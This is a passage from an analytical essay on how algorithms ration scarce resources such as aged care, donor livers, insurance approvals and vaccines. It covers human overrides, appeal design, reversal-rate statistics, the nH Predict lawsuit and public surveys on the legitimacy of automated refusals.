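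A commentary in Aged Care Insite argues that the errors of the 11 validated questionnaires inside the tool compound when the tool combines them. Independent errors partly cancel out if the algorithm adds up many scores, but errors do build up if a single wrong answer can push someone below a threshold. The department published information about the funding algorithm on 6 October, but the Ombudsman could not yet say whether outside experts could reproduce results from it. The commentary's other complaint, which is harder to answer, is that there are no studies of how well these assessments predict the services people go on to use or how they fare.

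So neither side knows how often the tool is wrong, and the case for an override depends heavily on that error rate. The government expects a review route for exceptional circumstances to begin in January 2027. It has set aside A$18.1 million to review and refine the algorithm, according to The Medical Republic's *DoHDA to spend $18m on review of controversial assessment algorithm*. An independent review of funding levels and priority categories should reach Parliament in the first half of 2027. The reviewers could help most by taking a random sample of recent cases, having two clinicians assess each person without seeing the tool's result, and publishing how often the clinicians agree with each other and with the tool.

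### Exception points for liver patients

The American liver allocation system has allowed exceptions for more than two decades, long enough to show what happens when they become common. It ranks most adults by MELD, a score that uses blood tests to estimate how likely a patient is to die soon without a transplant. MELD does not reflect how urgently some patients need a transplant. Someone with liver cancer may have good blood results while a tumour grows towards the point where a transplant can no longer cure them.

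Patients whose tumours meet set criteria get a standard exception score. For less typical problems, the patient's hospital has to apply to the National Liver Review Board. Patients cannot apply themselves, so their chances of an exception depend heavily on how willing their doctors are to apply and how well they write the application.

The national board replaced 11 regional boards in May 2019 because approval rates for similar requests differed across the country. Each request goes to five randomly chosen reviewers, so some patients are refused only because of which reviewers they got. When the board started, four of the five had to vote in favour. The threshold matters a lot in borderline cases. If 70% of all reviewers would approve a request, it has a 53% chance of getting at least four votes but an 84% chance of getting at least three.

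Boards have historically approved most requests, perhaps because hospitals apply only when they have a strong case. But reviewers may also find it hard to refuse, because they read a letter about one named patient and nothing about the person that patient would overtake.

Suppose ten livers are available, and the five lowest-ranked patients due to receive one have scores of 28 or 29. If hospitals obtain exception scores of 30 for five patients further down the list, the first five miss out, although their own health has not changed. Their hospitals now have a reason to apply for exceptions too. If every patient eventually got five extra points, the original order would return, but if a few hospitals never applied, their patients would be five points behind for no medical reason. *Excess mortality on the liver transplant waiting list* (Northup et al., 2015) calls the general rise in scores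 MELD inflation and links it to deaths among people waiting.

The cancer exception shows how hard it is to choose the right number of points. In 2002 a patient with a single tumour of between two and five centimetres got a score of 29. This moved cancer patients up the list too fast, so the transplant network cut the score to 24 in 2003 and 22 in 2005. The score still rose every three months while the patient waited, whereas other patients moved up only by getting sicker. In 2015 the network added a six-month delay, and since 2019 the standard exception has put most of these patients three points below the median score of recent recipients in the area, so their scores no longer climb automatically. The network took 17 years to make these changes, and could make them only because it had a record of every exception and its outcome.

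### Do people improve on the algorithm?

Overrides can help only if people change wrong results more often than they spoil right ones. Let e be the share of the algorithm's results that are wrong, d the share of wrong results that the assessor corrects, and f the share of right results that she changes by mistake. Overrides reduce the number of errors if:

e × d > (1 − e) × f

Suppose an algorithm decides 1,000 cases and gets 50 wrong. A human assessor who corrects 60% of the wrong decisions and wrongly overturns 5% of the correct ones would fix 30 errors but create about 48, raising the total to about 68. If the algorithm got 200 cases wrong, the same assessor would reduce the total to 120. If a second reader then reviewed her changes, approving 90% of the good ones and blocking 60% of the bad ones, the totals would fall to 42 and 108.

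| Errors per 1,000 cases | Algorithm wrong in 5% | Algorithm wrong in 20% |
|---|---|---|
| No override | 50 | 200 |
| Assessor alone | 68 | 120 |
| Assessor and second reader | 42 | 108 |

Research on real decisions mostly fits this arithmetic. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people working with an AI system did 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Combining them helped when the people were better than the AI and hurt when the AI was better.

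*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied American bail judges who could override an algorithm's recommendations. When they did, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and most did no better than chance. The other 10% beat it on both accuracy and fairness. Those judges seemed to make more use of relevant information that the algorithm lacked, and to react less to striking details. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018) found a similar pattern at 15 companies that tested applicants for low-skilled service jobs. Managers who more often hired against the test results ended up with workers who left sooner.

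The best evidence for overrides comes from a software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff who take calls about possible child abuse were shown some wrong risk scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that staff were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, even though they did not know about the fault and some overrides needed a supervisor's approval. The callers had told them things that didn't match the score. In a more recent randomised trial, *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025), child-protection workers kept the final decision, and giving them a risk score led to fewer children later going to hospital with injuries.

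People seem to improve on the software's decisions most when they know something it doesn't, and least when they reweigh the same facts. Australian assessors have met the person they are assessing, and the algorithm ignores their notes, so overrides are more promising there than they were for most bail judges. However, none of these studies involved a fixed supply, where a mistaken override also takes something from a third person.

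### When the software should decline to decide

An allocator can have the software decide ordinary cases and refer unusual ones to staff, instead of letting staff change any result. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 applications are ordinary and 100 are unusual. The software gets 4% of the ordinary ones and 30% of the unusual ones wrong, while staff get 12% of either kind wrong. The software alone makes 66 errors and staff alone make 120. If the software refers exactly the unusual cases, the total falls to 48. If it refers only half of them, the total is 57, still fewer than either makes alone.

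Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) reached a similar conclusion about X-rays in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*. Showing radiologists an AI prediction did not improve their diagnoses on average, because they gave it too little weight and overlooked how much it overlapped with what they already knew. Giving them the patient's history did help. The study suggests that, unless doctors can learn to use the predictions better, it is usually best to give each case to either the AI or a doctor, not both.

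A fixed-rule system like the IAT has no built-in measure of confidence, but its operators could construct one by rerunning each assessment, changing one answer at a time by one step. If any single change shifts the person by two funding levels, or from standard to urgent, the case should go to a clinician. So should any assessment missing an important answer. The reruns would catch people near a threshold but miss someone with motor neurone disease whose answers all look ordinary on the day of the visit, so assessors also need to be able to refer cases themselves.

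When supply is short, a referral can become a refusal through delay, because places go to other people while the file waits for review. The allocator should set a deadline and either hold a place until then or pay an interim amount. Neither is possible in a match run, where a liver has to be placed within hours, so American hospitals settle exception scores in advance.

### Conditions for a useful override

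An assessor who overrides the rule should have to record a fact about the person that the rule didn't use, such as "has lost the use of her right hand since August." Someone else can check that fact, and it gives anyone refused or overtaken because of the override a specific claim to dispute. "Needs more help than the score suggests" is not enough, because it only reweighs answers the rule already used.

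A second reader should then decide whether the fact is true and whether it justifies the change. In the example above, the second reading turned a harmful override into a useful one, but only because the reader's judgement was independent. A colleague from the same office may share the first assessor's habits or want to avoid an argument, so it is better to send the case to another region. The second reader should also see how the change will disadvantage others in the queue. In Allegheny County, staff still rejected wrong scores when they needed approval to do so, so the extra step need not deter justified overrides. In urgent cases, the change can take effect at once and the second reader can check it within a few days.

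The allocator also has to count overrides by reason, assessor, region and direction. At the Senate hearing, the Australian department could not say how often assessors had challenged the algorithm's outcome. A count would show whether one region overrides ten times as often as another, which was the government's worry about the old system. It would also show whether nearly all the changes go upwards, as they probably would, and how much money they take from people still waiting. A strict annual limit on that money would leave someone with an exceptional need in the last month of the year with nothing, so it would be better to review the rule when overrides reach the limit.

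The people who maintain the rule need to use the overrides to improve it. If 40 assessors in three months write that a patient is declining fast, the form needs a question about the speed of decline, and the rule should cover those cases without an override. Maintainers also need to check whether the overrides were right by comparing how much care those patients used over the next six months with how much a random sample of patients without overrides used. Without that comparison, an override that only gave a persuasive family more hours would look like a success.

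## Appeals when the resource is limited

The refused person starts an appeal, whereas an override starts when someone inside the allocator notices that a result is wrong. If the appeal succeeds, the allocator must find something to give that person. A tax office can pay a refund, but a council that has given out all 40 of its respite places has none left to offer.

### Who pays for a successful appeal

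A clerk typed the carer's 54 hours as 44. Her correct score was 71 and the cutoff was 70, so she should have received a place instead of the last person who did. Suppose she wins her appeal a month later.

The council could give her the next available place. Nobody would lose anything they have been promised, though whoever would otherwise have got that place will go without and probably never know why. If no place comes free until next quarter, the promise adds little, because her correct score by then will be 74, which would have won a place in each of the last four rounds. Correcting her record would probably be enough to get her a place, but neither step would make up for the winter she spent without a break.

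Alternatively, the council could hold back a few places until the appeals are finished. Suppose each of the 72 refused carers independently has a 2% chance of winning an appeal.

| Places held back | Chance of more successful appeals than places | Average number of places left over |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 77% | 0 |
| 1 | 42% | 0.2 |
| 2 | 17% | 0.8 |
| 3 | 6% | 1.6 |

The council can offer any leftover places to the next people in the ranking, so the main drawback of a reserve is that those people wait a few weeks longer. That is workable for housing or respite places, but not for a liver, which has to go to someone within hours. The calculation also depends on errors being unrelated. If one clerk misread a whole batch of forms, ten appeals might succeed at once, and a reserve of three would be far too small.

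The council's other option is to take back the place of the person who scored 70. This restores the correct order, but it harms someone who did nothing wrong and may already have booked a train to see her sister. The council would also have to hear her case, which turns a complaint against the council into a dispute between two carers. The council can reduce this harm by telling the last two or three people served that their places are provisional until the appeal deadline. They then know they could lose their places before they make plans, and the council doesn't have to keep any places empty.

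Since the mistake was the council's, the best remedy is to pay for a 41st place if any care home has a bed. When money can't buy another unit, the allocator can keep a reserve or make provisional offers if it hands out the resource in rounds. With organs, the only possible remedy is the next one available. If a liver patient was wrongly passed over, correcting their score and letting the ranking decide is usually better than moving them to the top of the next match run, because the patient who ranks first in that run may be closer to death and had no part in the error.

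### The UK panel for liver patients

The National Appeals Panel, set up in January 2011, mostly avoids this problem because it reviews decisions that a patient is ineligible, so it decides only who may join the waiting list for a liver. The current rules are in the NHS Blood and Transplant eligibility policy.

Any clinician at a designated transplant centre can appeal, but patients cannot. The clinician writes to the chair of the Liver Advisory Group, who also chairs the appeals panel but has no vote. Each of the seven UK liver transplant centres sends two representatives and has one vote. The centre proposing the patient may not vote, so an appeal needs four votes from the other six, and failing to answer has the same effect as voting no.

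For an ordinary case, the panel should decide within five working days of receiving all the information. If it has not decided after seven, the chair decides alone. When a patient may die within days, the chair first checks that the case is a valid appeal, and the centres then have 12 hours to reply. Four positive replies are again enough.

The patient must have a better than 50% chance of being alive, with an acceptable quality of life, five years after the transplant, and a more than 9% risk of dying from liver disease within a year without one. A patient can also qualify if the disease makes life unacceptable despite full treatment and a transplant would correct that, but the policy is unclear about whether such a patient must also meet the survival threshold. Ordinary applicants face the same survival threshold, so the panel is more flexible about which conditions it accepts than about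 the expected result.

There is no further appeal, although a centre can resubmit a case if it has new information. Children's cases go to the two other paediatric centres. A separate panel, which normally meets monthly, deals with very early liver cancers and benign tumours called adenomas.

From 2011 to 2020, clinicians submitted 149 appeals. The panel approved 128 (86%) and declined 19, and the centres withdrew two. It approved 52 of the 56 most urgent adult requests, 66 of the 83 other adult requests, and all ten children's requests. Most refusals concerned cancers that were likely to come back.

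Approval puts a patient on the list but gives them no priority over others on it. Patients approved as super-urgent join a list that comes before the ordinary one, but they too have no priority within their list. Of the 118 adults who overturned an ineligibility refusal, 95 received a transplant. Twelve of the other 23 missed out because of the shortage: ten came off the list because they deteriorated, and two died waiting.

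Of the adults who received a transplant, 98% were alive after one year and 90% after five, compared with about 95% and 83% nationally for first, non-urgent transplants. The comparison is rough, because the appeal patients had a median age of only 39 and nearly half were super-urgent cases, but it suggests that the panel did not waste livers. Counting the nine children who had transplants, successful appeals used 103 livers from deceased donors in ten years, nearly all of which would otherwise have gone to other people on the list. At about ten livers a year, the effect on those people was small, though they had no say in the decisions.

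The 86% covers only patients whose clinicians filed an appeal, so it does not measure the share of all excluded patients who deserve a transplant. Clinicians know what the other centres will accept and have little reason to submit a hopeless case. A patient whose team is reluctant to appeal has one other option under the policy, a second opinion from another centre, which "should not be refused."

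### Reversals in Medicare Advantage

Medicare Advantage plans are private alternatives to the US government's own Medicare coverage. They refuse requests mainly because they judge the care medically unnecessary or the paperwork inadequate. When an appeal succeeds, the insurer pays, so no other patient directly loses a place. The plans are useful here because they produce far more appeals than any transplant service.

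The most complete recent figures come from the health policy research organisation KFF, in *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026). Insurers fully or partly refused 4.1 million requests (7.7%). Patients or their doctors appealed against 11.5% of those refusals, and insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7% of the refusals they appealed against.

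In 2025, the six largest insurers refused 12% of standard requests and reversed 67% of the refusals that people appealed, according to KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026). These figures don't show that appeals have become harder to win, because the two years cover different sets of companies and KFF weighted the later figures by enrolment. The 2025 figures are also less complete, since the insurers did not have to publish how many appeals they received.

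If a Medicare Advantage plan upholds its own refusal, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer. Medicaid managed care plans and marketplace insurers have no such automatic review, and they reversed a smaller share of refusals on appeal (47% and 43%). Federal inspectors have suggested that the automatic review makes plans consider the first appeal more carefully. The patients and services also differ, so automatic review may explain only part of the gap.

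The success rate of appeals also varies by type of care. HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026), by the inspector general of the US health department, examined requests to enter a skilled nursing facility after a hospital stay. In June 2024, 19 companies refused 12% of these requests. People appealed 18% of the refusals and won 95% of those appeals. HHS OIG's *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care* found that only 36% of appeals succeeded for long-term care hospitals.

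One contractor, naviHealth, handled half of the nursing-facility requests. It refused 14% of them, compared with 11% when insurers handled requests themselves. Insurers reversed 97% of its refusals on appeal. NaviHealth belongs to UnitedHealth Group, the defendant in the best-known lawsuit over software and refusals of care.

### The lawsuit over nH Predict

Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man from Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealthcare stopped paying for his rehabilitation after about 19 days, and his family paid for nearly a year of care until he died. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* (Potter, 2026) recounts the case, a lawsuit that the families of two dead members filed in November 2023. The lawsuit concerns nH Predict, a naviHealth program that predicts how many days of care a patient will need by comparing them with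 about six million earlier patients.

The families allege that UnitedHealth used the nH Predict program to refuse care in breach of its insurance contracts. They also allege that about 90% of appealed refusals were reversed, but that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. *Your Denial Doesn't Have to Be Correct* (Zachary, 2026) notes that UnitedHealth disputes the allegations and denies using the program to make coverage decisions.

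No court has yet decided who is right. In February 2025 a federal judge dismissed several claims but let those for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith proceed. These depend on whether UnitedHealth kept its promise that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions, according to *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*, in Becker's. In March 2026 the court ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents, fully or partly granting six of the families' seven categories of request, as reported in *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*, also in Becker's.

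On 1 September 2026, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota let UnitedHealth amend its defence and gave the families until 14 October to name their experts (*Scheduling Order*, 2026). The company wanted to add a filed-rate defence, which broadly means that courts should not award damages that would in effect change a price regulators have approved. The families had objected that the deadline for such changes had passed more than a year earlier (*Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion*, 2026).

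The inspector general's finding about naviHealth does not settle the case either. It covers requests to enter a nursing facility, but Lokken's family complains that the insurer stopped paying once he was in one. The inspector general also did not attribute the refusals to nH Predict. A 97% reversal rate is strong evidence that something was wrong with the initial reviews, but software, hurried staff or missing records could each have caused it.

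### What a reversal rate proves

News stories have turned the families' allegation into a "90% error rate". Suppose an insurer refuses 7,000 requests, 770 people appeal and 616 of them win. The reversal rate is 80%, close to the Medicare Advantage figure for 2024. If the reviewers decided every appeal correctly, 616 of the refusals were wrong and 154 were right. About the other 6,230, the appeals reveal nothing. Perhaps none of them was wrong, or perhaps all were. With N refusals, A appeals and W wins:

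W ≤ number wrongly refused ≤ W + (N − A)

The number wrongly refused is therefore between 616 and 6,846, or between 9% and 98% of all refusals. For Medicare Advantage in 2024, the same calculation gives a range from about 380,000 to about 4 million. With the families' alleged figures, 14 of the 7,000 people would appeal and about 13 would win, giving a range from 13 to 6,999. A 90% reversal rate based on so few appeals is almost no evidence about the refusals that nobody appealed.

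Even the lower limit depends on what counts as a wrong refusal. KFF points out that a reversal may mean the first request lacked a document. If missing documents explained 200 of the 616 reversals, the insurer would have decided those cases correctly on the file it had, and the lower limit would fall to 416. Those patients still went without care they needed, so reviewers should record whether a decision changed because of new evidence or because the first decision-maker misread the original evidence. The upper limit can also be too low, since reviewers sometimes uphold bad refusals.

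An insurer can narrow the range by re-deciding a random sample of refusals that nobody appealed. If it checks 200 of the 6,230 and finds 30 wrong (15%), that suggests about 935 wrong refusals among people who did not appeal and about 1,550 in total. Allowing for sampling error, the total is probably between 1,240 and 1,860. With only 200 extra reviews, the range is a tenth as wide as before.

### People who do not appeal

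It is tempting to assume that people who accept a refusal mostly had weak cases. Traditional Medicare, which requires advance approval for only a few services, offers some evidence against this. KFF's figures for 2022 break down the appeals by type:

| Service refused | Share appealed | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Non-emergency ambulance transport | 19.6% | 26.3% |
| Certain outpatient hospital services | 6.6% | 22.2% |
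| Medical equipment and supplies | 1.5% | 63.9% |

People who were refused equipment, such as a powered wheelchair, appealed least often but won most often, in 64% of appeals. Those who appealed may have had the best evidence, so the others might not have won at the same rate. But a low appeal rate doesn't show that the refusals were sound. Someone who needs one wheelchair doesn't have the financial reason to learn the appeals process that an ambulance company has when it makes the same trip every week.

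Appeal rates also depend on the insurer. In Medicare Advantage in 2024, people appealed 1.6% of refusals at Kaiser and 19.9% at CVS. Differences in members' health alone could hardly explain this twelvefold gap. Kaiser generally runs its own hospitals and works with an affiliated medical group, so its doctors may settle more disagreements before a formal refusal or be less willing to challenge one.

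Zachary argues that the people who give up are often too ill, frightened or busy to fight. This is plausible, and the same worry arose over frail people and aged-care reviews in Australia. It can't be confirmed from the Medicare figures, because insurers report totals for each contract, not the age, income, language or illness of the people they refuse. To learn who drops out, an allocator has to use data it already holds to compare the people who appealed with those who did not.

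### Letting people rerun the decision

Some people do not appeal because they have nothing to base an appeal on. In *Beyond Explanation*, Stewart (2026) distinguishes knowing why a system refused a request from being able to test whether the refusal was right. Stewart proposes counterfactual interrogation rights, which would let a refused person change the inputs, run the system again and see the result. Unlike with a counterfactual explanation, the refused person would choose the changes.

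They would have 30 days to ask for access and could run up to 50 tests on the version of the model that refused them. They would see scores but not the model's workings. The tests would use changes that ought to make no difference, such as another way of writing a name or a different term for the same illness. A result would count as grounds for appeal if it did any of the following:

- turned a refusal into an acceptance, or the reverse;
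- moved the person by more than 15 percentile points;
- moved someone already near the cutoff by more than 5 percentile points;
- fitted a known pattern of discrimination in at least three tests.

Stewart's example is Maria, who is 58 and gets a score of 0.42 from a hiring program that requires 0.60. When she changes her graduation year from 1991 to 2011, her score rises to 0.71. She does not win automatically, but the employer now has to explain why the year should matter.

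To support the idea, Stewart examined 168 legal disputes over algorithms. Among the disputes that had ended, people succeeded in 101 of the 109 where they obtained evidence about the system, and in 1 of the 11 where they did not. Four people received detailed explanations but no evidence, and all four lost. As Stewart acknowledges, this does not prove that obtaining evidence caused people to win. Lawyers turn down cases they can't prove, and a strong case may be more likely to win both access and the final judgment. Stewart also classified all the cases alone. The argument for the right therefore rests mainly on fairness.

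Shortage makes the tests harder to interpret. A carer's rank depends on the other applicants, so the council would have to keep a copy of the whole round and rerun her case against it. Five percentile points among 112 applicants is about six places, and where many scores are close together, a one-point change in her score could move her that far. Even if a test showed that the model marks down certain names, the council would have to rank everyone again to find out whether she should have had a place, because removing the fault would change other people's scores too.

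Both sides could also cheat. A limit of 50 tests stops one person from mapping the whole scoring system, but 72 refused carers would have 3,600 tests between them, and an adviser could pool the results. An organisation could detect when someone is testing and hide the bias, much as some carmakers cheated on emissions tests. Stewart suggests unannounced checks by regulators and penalties for treating test cases differently.

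Most people would also not know what to test. In American housing, trained testers, rather than families looking for a flat, check for discrimination. Stewart's proposal would run a standard set of 10 to 15 tests automatically on request, with a plain-language report and publicly funded help for difficult cases. This seems to be its most useful part. A simple points score like the council's doesn't need a testing portal, because people can do the same tests by hand with a printed guide.

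### Designing the appeal

The deadline for deciding an appeal should depend on the harm of waiting. If the risk of death is constant, a liver patient with a 9% risk of dying within a year has about a 0.2% risk of dying during a one-week review. A patient with a 50% risk of dying within three days would have an 80% risk over the same week and an 11% risk over 12 hours. The UK panel is therefore right to have two timetables, and in ventilator triage even 12 hours would be too long. An allocator also needs a rule for missed deadlines, such as the panel chair's power to decide alone.

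People who already receive a service should normally keep it during the appeal. Lokken's family could pay for his care, but many families could not, and winning months later is little use to someone who has already had to leave a nursing facility. If supply is fixed, though, and 20 people each appeal against a cut of ten hours of home care a week, letting them keep those hours for six weeks uses 1,200 hours that could have gone to others. A two-week deadline for deciding appeals reduces that to 400. A new applicant should keep their waiting time and their place in the next round, and should get whatever interim help isn't rationed.

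The reviewer must be able to see the actual reason for the refusal and change it. In the carer's case, the reviewer must see her data, the rule, her points, the cutoff and the ranking with names removed. The reviewer should be able to correct the 44 in her data to 54, recalculate the score, grant an exception and order a remedy. A reviewer who could check only whether the software ran properly would have upheld her refusal, because the software did run properly. If the reviewer can declare the refusal wrong but can't draw on a reserve or give her the next place, she can win the appeal and still receive only a letter.

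When an appeal exposes a mistake, the allocator should look for everyone else it affected, including those who never complained. If the clerk misread the hours on 12 forms, the council has to correct all 12 and rank the round again. If only three of them then cross the cutoff, the available remedies should go to those three in order of their corrected scores. Giving a place only to the person who appealed would reward persistence over need. Repeated successful appeals, like repeated overrides, should lead to a change in the rule. The UK liver panel, which has approved several appeals for conditions such as acute intermittent porphyria, can recommend new eligibility criteria so that later patients with the same condition don't need a doctor willing to appeal for them.

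## Why the public accepts or rejects refusals

An appeal can correct a mistake about one person, but it rarely settles an argument about the rule. Lünich and Kieslich (2022), in *Exploring the roles of trust and social group preference*, describe two such arguments from the first months of COVID-19 vaccination. In December 2020 Stanford's medical centre used an algorithm to choose who got its first doses. The algorithm counted age but ignored contact with infected patients, so administrators and doctors working from home came ahead of most front-line doctors, and junior doctors protested. Early in 2021 Bavaria ranked people for appointments by age. People over 80 shared a priority group with medical staff and other high-risk people under 80, so the software gave each of the younger people a random age between 80 and 100. A woman of exactly 80 therefore had about a 95% chance of ranking below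 any particular nurse.

The people who complained were right in both cases. Public opinion is not always so reliable, so it helps to keep the two senses of legitimacy apart. *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (Stone and Mittelstadt, 2024) argues that research on automated decisions often treats public belief as if it settled whether a system deserves its power. The public thought well of Volkswagen and Enron until their misconduct came out. People may judge software even less well, because they stop questioning systems they use every day, calculations look objective, and companies keep the details secret. Acceptance still matters in practice, because some people may decide not to donate if they distrust how a health service allocates livers.

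### When a refusal deserves acceptance

The best-known answer in health care comes from the philosopher Norman Daniels and the psychiatrist James Sabin, who developed it in the late 1990s with American insurers in mind. They started from the fact that reasonable people can agree on the need for limits and still disagree about the principles for setting them. One person wants to treat the sickest first and another wants to save the most years of life, and no argument has persuaded everyone how to trade one aim against the other. Daniels and Sabin therefore looked for a fair process, which they called accountability for reasonableness. It has four conditions:

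- **Publicity:** anyone can find out what the organisation decided and why.
- **Relevance:** fair-minded people who want to cooperate would accept the reasons as relevant to meeting needs with limited resources.
- **Revision and appeal:** people can challenge a decision, and the organisation changes it if new evidence or arguments warrant that.
- **Enforcement:** a regulator or a binding commitment makes sure that the organisation meets the other three.

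The UK liver score only partly meets this test. The weights are public, but staff told Sarah Meredith that she would not understand them, and she could not appeal her ranking. The developers chose a five-year window because they lacked longer follow-up data, but a 30-year-old could fairly deny that this is a relevant reason for ranking her below someone who would gain fewer years. In Idaho's dispute over home-care budgets, a federal court provided the enforcement.

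Some critics find the framework too procedural. New York's ventilator protocol may give the last machine to one patient and Pittsburgh's to another, yet hospitals using either could meet all four conditions. The family of the patient who dies learns that the process was fair, but not that the result was. Daniels and Sabin can reply that there is no agreed principle for choosing between the two protocols, which is a good reply when both rules are defensible. The reply is weaker when one rule is indefensible, because only the relevance condition could exclude that rule, and the condition depends on who counts as fair-minded. A committee with no disabled members might accept a diagnosis as a relevant reason for refusing someone. Some limits, such as a ban on discrimination, should therefore be set before the committee meets.

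Automation creates another difficulty because the framework assumes that someone can both explain a decision and change it. The official who signs a refusal may be unable to alter it, as with Australia's aged-care tool, while the people who chose the weights work elsewhere. Stone and Mittelstadt argue that involving these people creates a new power relationship, which needs its own justification even if the public body was already entitled to decide. Their example is COMPAS, a risk program that gave the company Northpointe influence over whether American defendants stayed in jail before trial. Consent seldom justifies this power, because people can't opt out and don't know how the system works. Stone and Mittelstadt are more hopeful about democratic authorisation. For an allocator, that would mean an elected or publicly appointed body adopting the weights in its own name and a named official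 answering for them, regardless of who wrote the code.

### The result matters more than who decides

Lünich and Kieslich surveyed 1,602 Germans in the spring of 2021, while vaccines were still rationed. Each person read that either teachers or prisoners would be vaccinated early, and that either a computer system or Germany's expert vaccination commission had made the decision. Participants rated the decision's legitimacy from 1 to 5 by responding to statements such as "I accept the decision."

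Earlier in the survey, respondents had rated early vaccination of teachers 4.31 out of 5 on average, and of prisoners 2.09. Putting prisoners first lowered the legitimacy rating by 0.66 points, from about 3.3 to 2.7 (a standardised effect of −0.28). Whether the computer or the commission had decided made almost no difference. Lünich and Kieslich had expected trust in the decision-maker to soften the reaction to an unpopular choice, but the estimated softening was 0.02 points, indistinguishable from zero. Trust in AI did strongly predict whether people thought computers were suitable for distributing vaccines (a standardised effect of 0.56). So winning people's trust may help an agency introduce a system but may not make its unpopular decisions easier to accept.

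The legitimacy scale is flawed because it partly measures whether people liked the outcome. Two of its four statements are "I agree with the decision" and "I am satisfied with the decision". The finding also shows how far the two senses of legitimacy can diverge, because prisoners were at high risk of infection and there was a serious case for vaccinating them early.

Other surveys seem to contradict this indifference to who decides. Kaiser, Sunstein and Reisch (2025), in *On Preferring People to Algorithms*, gave representative samples in six countries ten scenarios, most involving serious risks. A strong majority in every country preferred a human decision-maker. Yet Rolison, Gooding and colleagues (2024), in *Who should decide how limited healthcare resources are prioritized?*, call autonomous technology a "compelling alternative to humans". Gabi Schaap and colleagues concluded that acceptance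 depended on benefits and control, not on the type of decision-maker, according to Radboud University's summary, *People are open to algorithms as long as they benefit from them* (2023).

Part of the explanation is probably what people compare the algorithm with. They may imagine a careful human expert with plenty of time, but an office short of places has to choose between less attractive methods. Johnson and Zhang (2025), in *Predictive Algorithms and Perceptions of Fairness*, asked a representative sample of American parents how schools should share out scarce tutoring. The options were a school counsellor's judgement, requests from parents, fixed rules, a lottery, and an algorithm that predicts which pupils will struggle. Parents rated the algorithm fairer than the other methods, and the gap was widest for the lottery. They mostly judged a method by how well they thought it found the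 pupils in need, which a lottery does not try to do.

The average hid differences by income and politics. Richer and more liberal parents liked the algorithm's impersonality, while poorer and more conservative parents put more faith in what counsellors and parents know about a child. Research on schools would not predict this, since well-off parents usually gain more from personal contact with staff.

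The public also supports some rules that ethicists reject. *How to Fairly Allocate Scarce Medical Resources* reports a survey of 1,267 people, some of them health professionals. About 84% of the lay respondents thought it fair to give donor organs to the sickest patients first, and about 70% thought it fair to use a waiting list. The ethicists Persad, Wertheimer and Emanuel had rejected both rules in a well-known paper. They argued that waiting lists favour the well-off and invite corruption, and that treating the sickest first ignores both a patient's prognosis and people who will be even sicker later. Waiting lists may appeal to people partly because those who are refused also learn that they have moved up the list.

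*Should AI allocate livers for transplant?* surveyed 172 members of the British public, recruited online. About 69% found using AI to allocate livers acceptable, and about 73% said it would not make them less likely to donate their organs. They valued accuracy above interpretability and empathy. The remaining 27% could still reduce the supply of organs. If one donor in 20 withdrew, the AI's better predictions would have to make up for 5% fewer livers.

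In *Should We Use Behavioural Predictions in Organ Allocation?*, Drezga-Kleiminger, Wilkinson and colleagues (2025) also asked 172 UK adults, possibly the same ones, which predictions should count.

| Prediction about the patient | Share who would use it |
|---|---|
| Will take their medication | 78.6% |
| Will drink less alcohol | 76.5% |
| Will commit less crime | 24.7% |
| Will contribute more to society | 21.2% |

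They also randomly split the respondents into two groups. In one, 91.9% accepted moving a patient down the list because of a prediction unrelated to behaviour. In the other, 69.8% accepted it when the prediction was that the patient would not take their medication, which is close to the judgement Piedmont's staff made about Waite. With about 86 people in each group, the true gap could plausibly be anything from 11 to 33 percentage points.

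This distinction may be impossible to maintain in a score. Drezga-Kleiminger and colleagues point out that the UK liver score includes hepatitis C status, which reflects a medical risk but is also associated with injecting drugs and drinking. They see no ethical difference between the two kinds of prediction and would allow both if they are accurate enough.

### How people judge a rule after losing

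Few respondents to a general survey will ever need a liver, so most judge the rule as outsiders. In *AI Resource Allocation*, Esch, Werner and colleagues (2025) tried to give people some experience of losing out. Their 929 German participants entered preferences for tasks at work, working hours, an allotment garden and a kindergarten place, then waited while an AI system supposedly dealt with a group of 40 others. Each participant got what they wanted in two of the four cases.

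People who got their choice rated the system as fairer and more trustworthy, and were more willing to accept its decision and use it again. The data favoured a model with this effect over one without it by a Bayes factor of more than 10¹⁵⁰ to 1, which measures the strength of the evidence, not the size of the effect. People were also more positive about the AI when they saw the task as mechanical rather than human.

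Esch and colleagues also varied the explanation. Some participants got none, some got a short list of the factors considered, and others got a technical account with a diagram of a neural network. The data favoured no overall effect of explanation by at least 300 to 1, and the explanations did not help the losers more than the winners.

This result suggests that openness alone may not make refusals popular, but it doesn't justify sending worse notices. The explanations described the system in general and didn't give participants their own figures to check. A refused carer needs those figures even if they don't improve her opinion of the council. Participants also knew they were testing a system, and those who lost were still assigned a different option, so a real refusal could easily provoke a stronger reaction.

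In *Ruled by robots* (Chugunova and Luhan, 2022), participants' earnings depended on how money was redistributed, and over 60% wanted an algorithm rather than a person to decide. But participants rated the actual decisions mainly by their own earnings and their own idea of fairness. They tolerated a result that departed from their ideal if it followed some recognisable principle, and reacted much more harshly if it followed none. An allocator can't grant every request, but it can make sure its results follow a principle it has stated.

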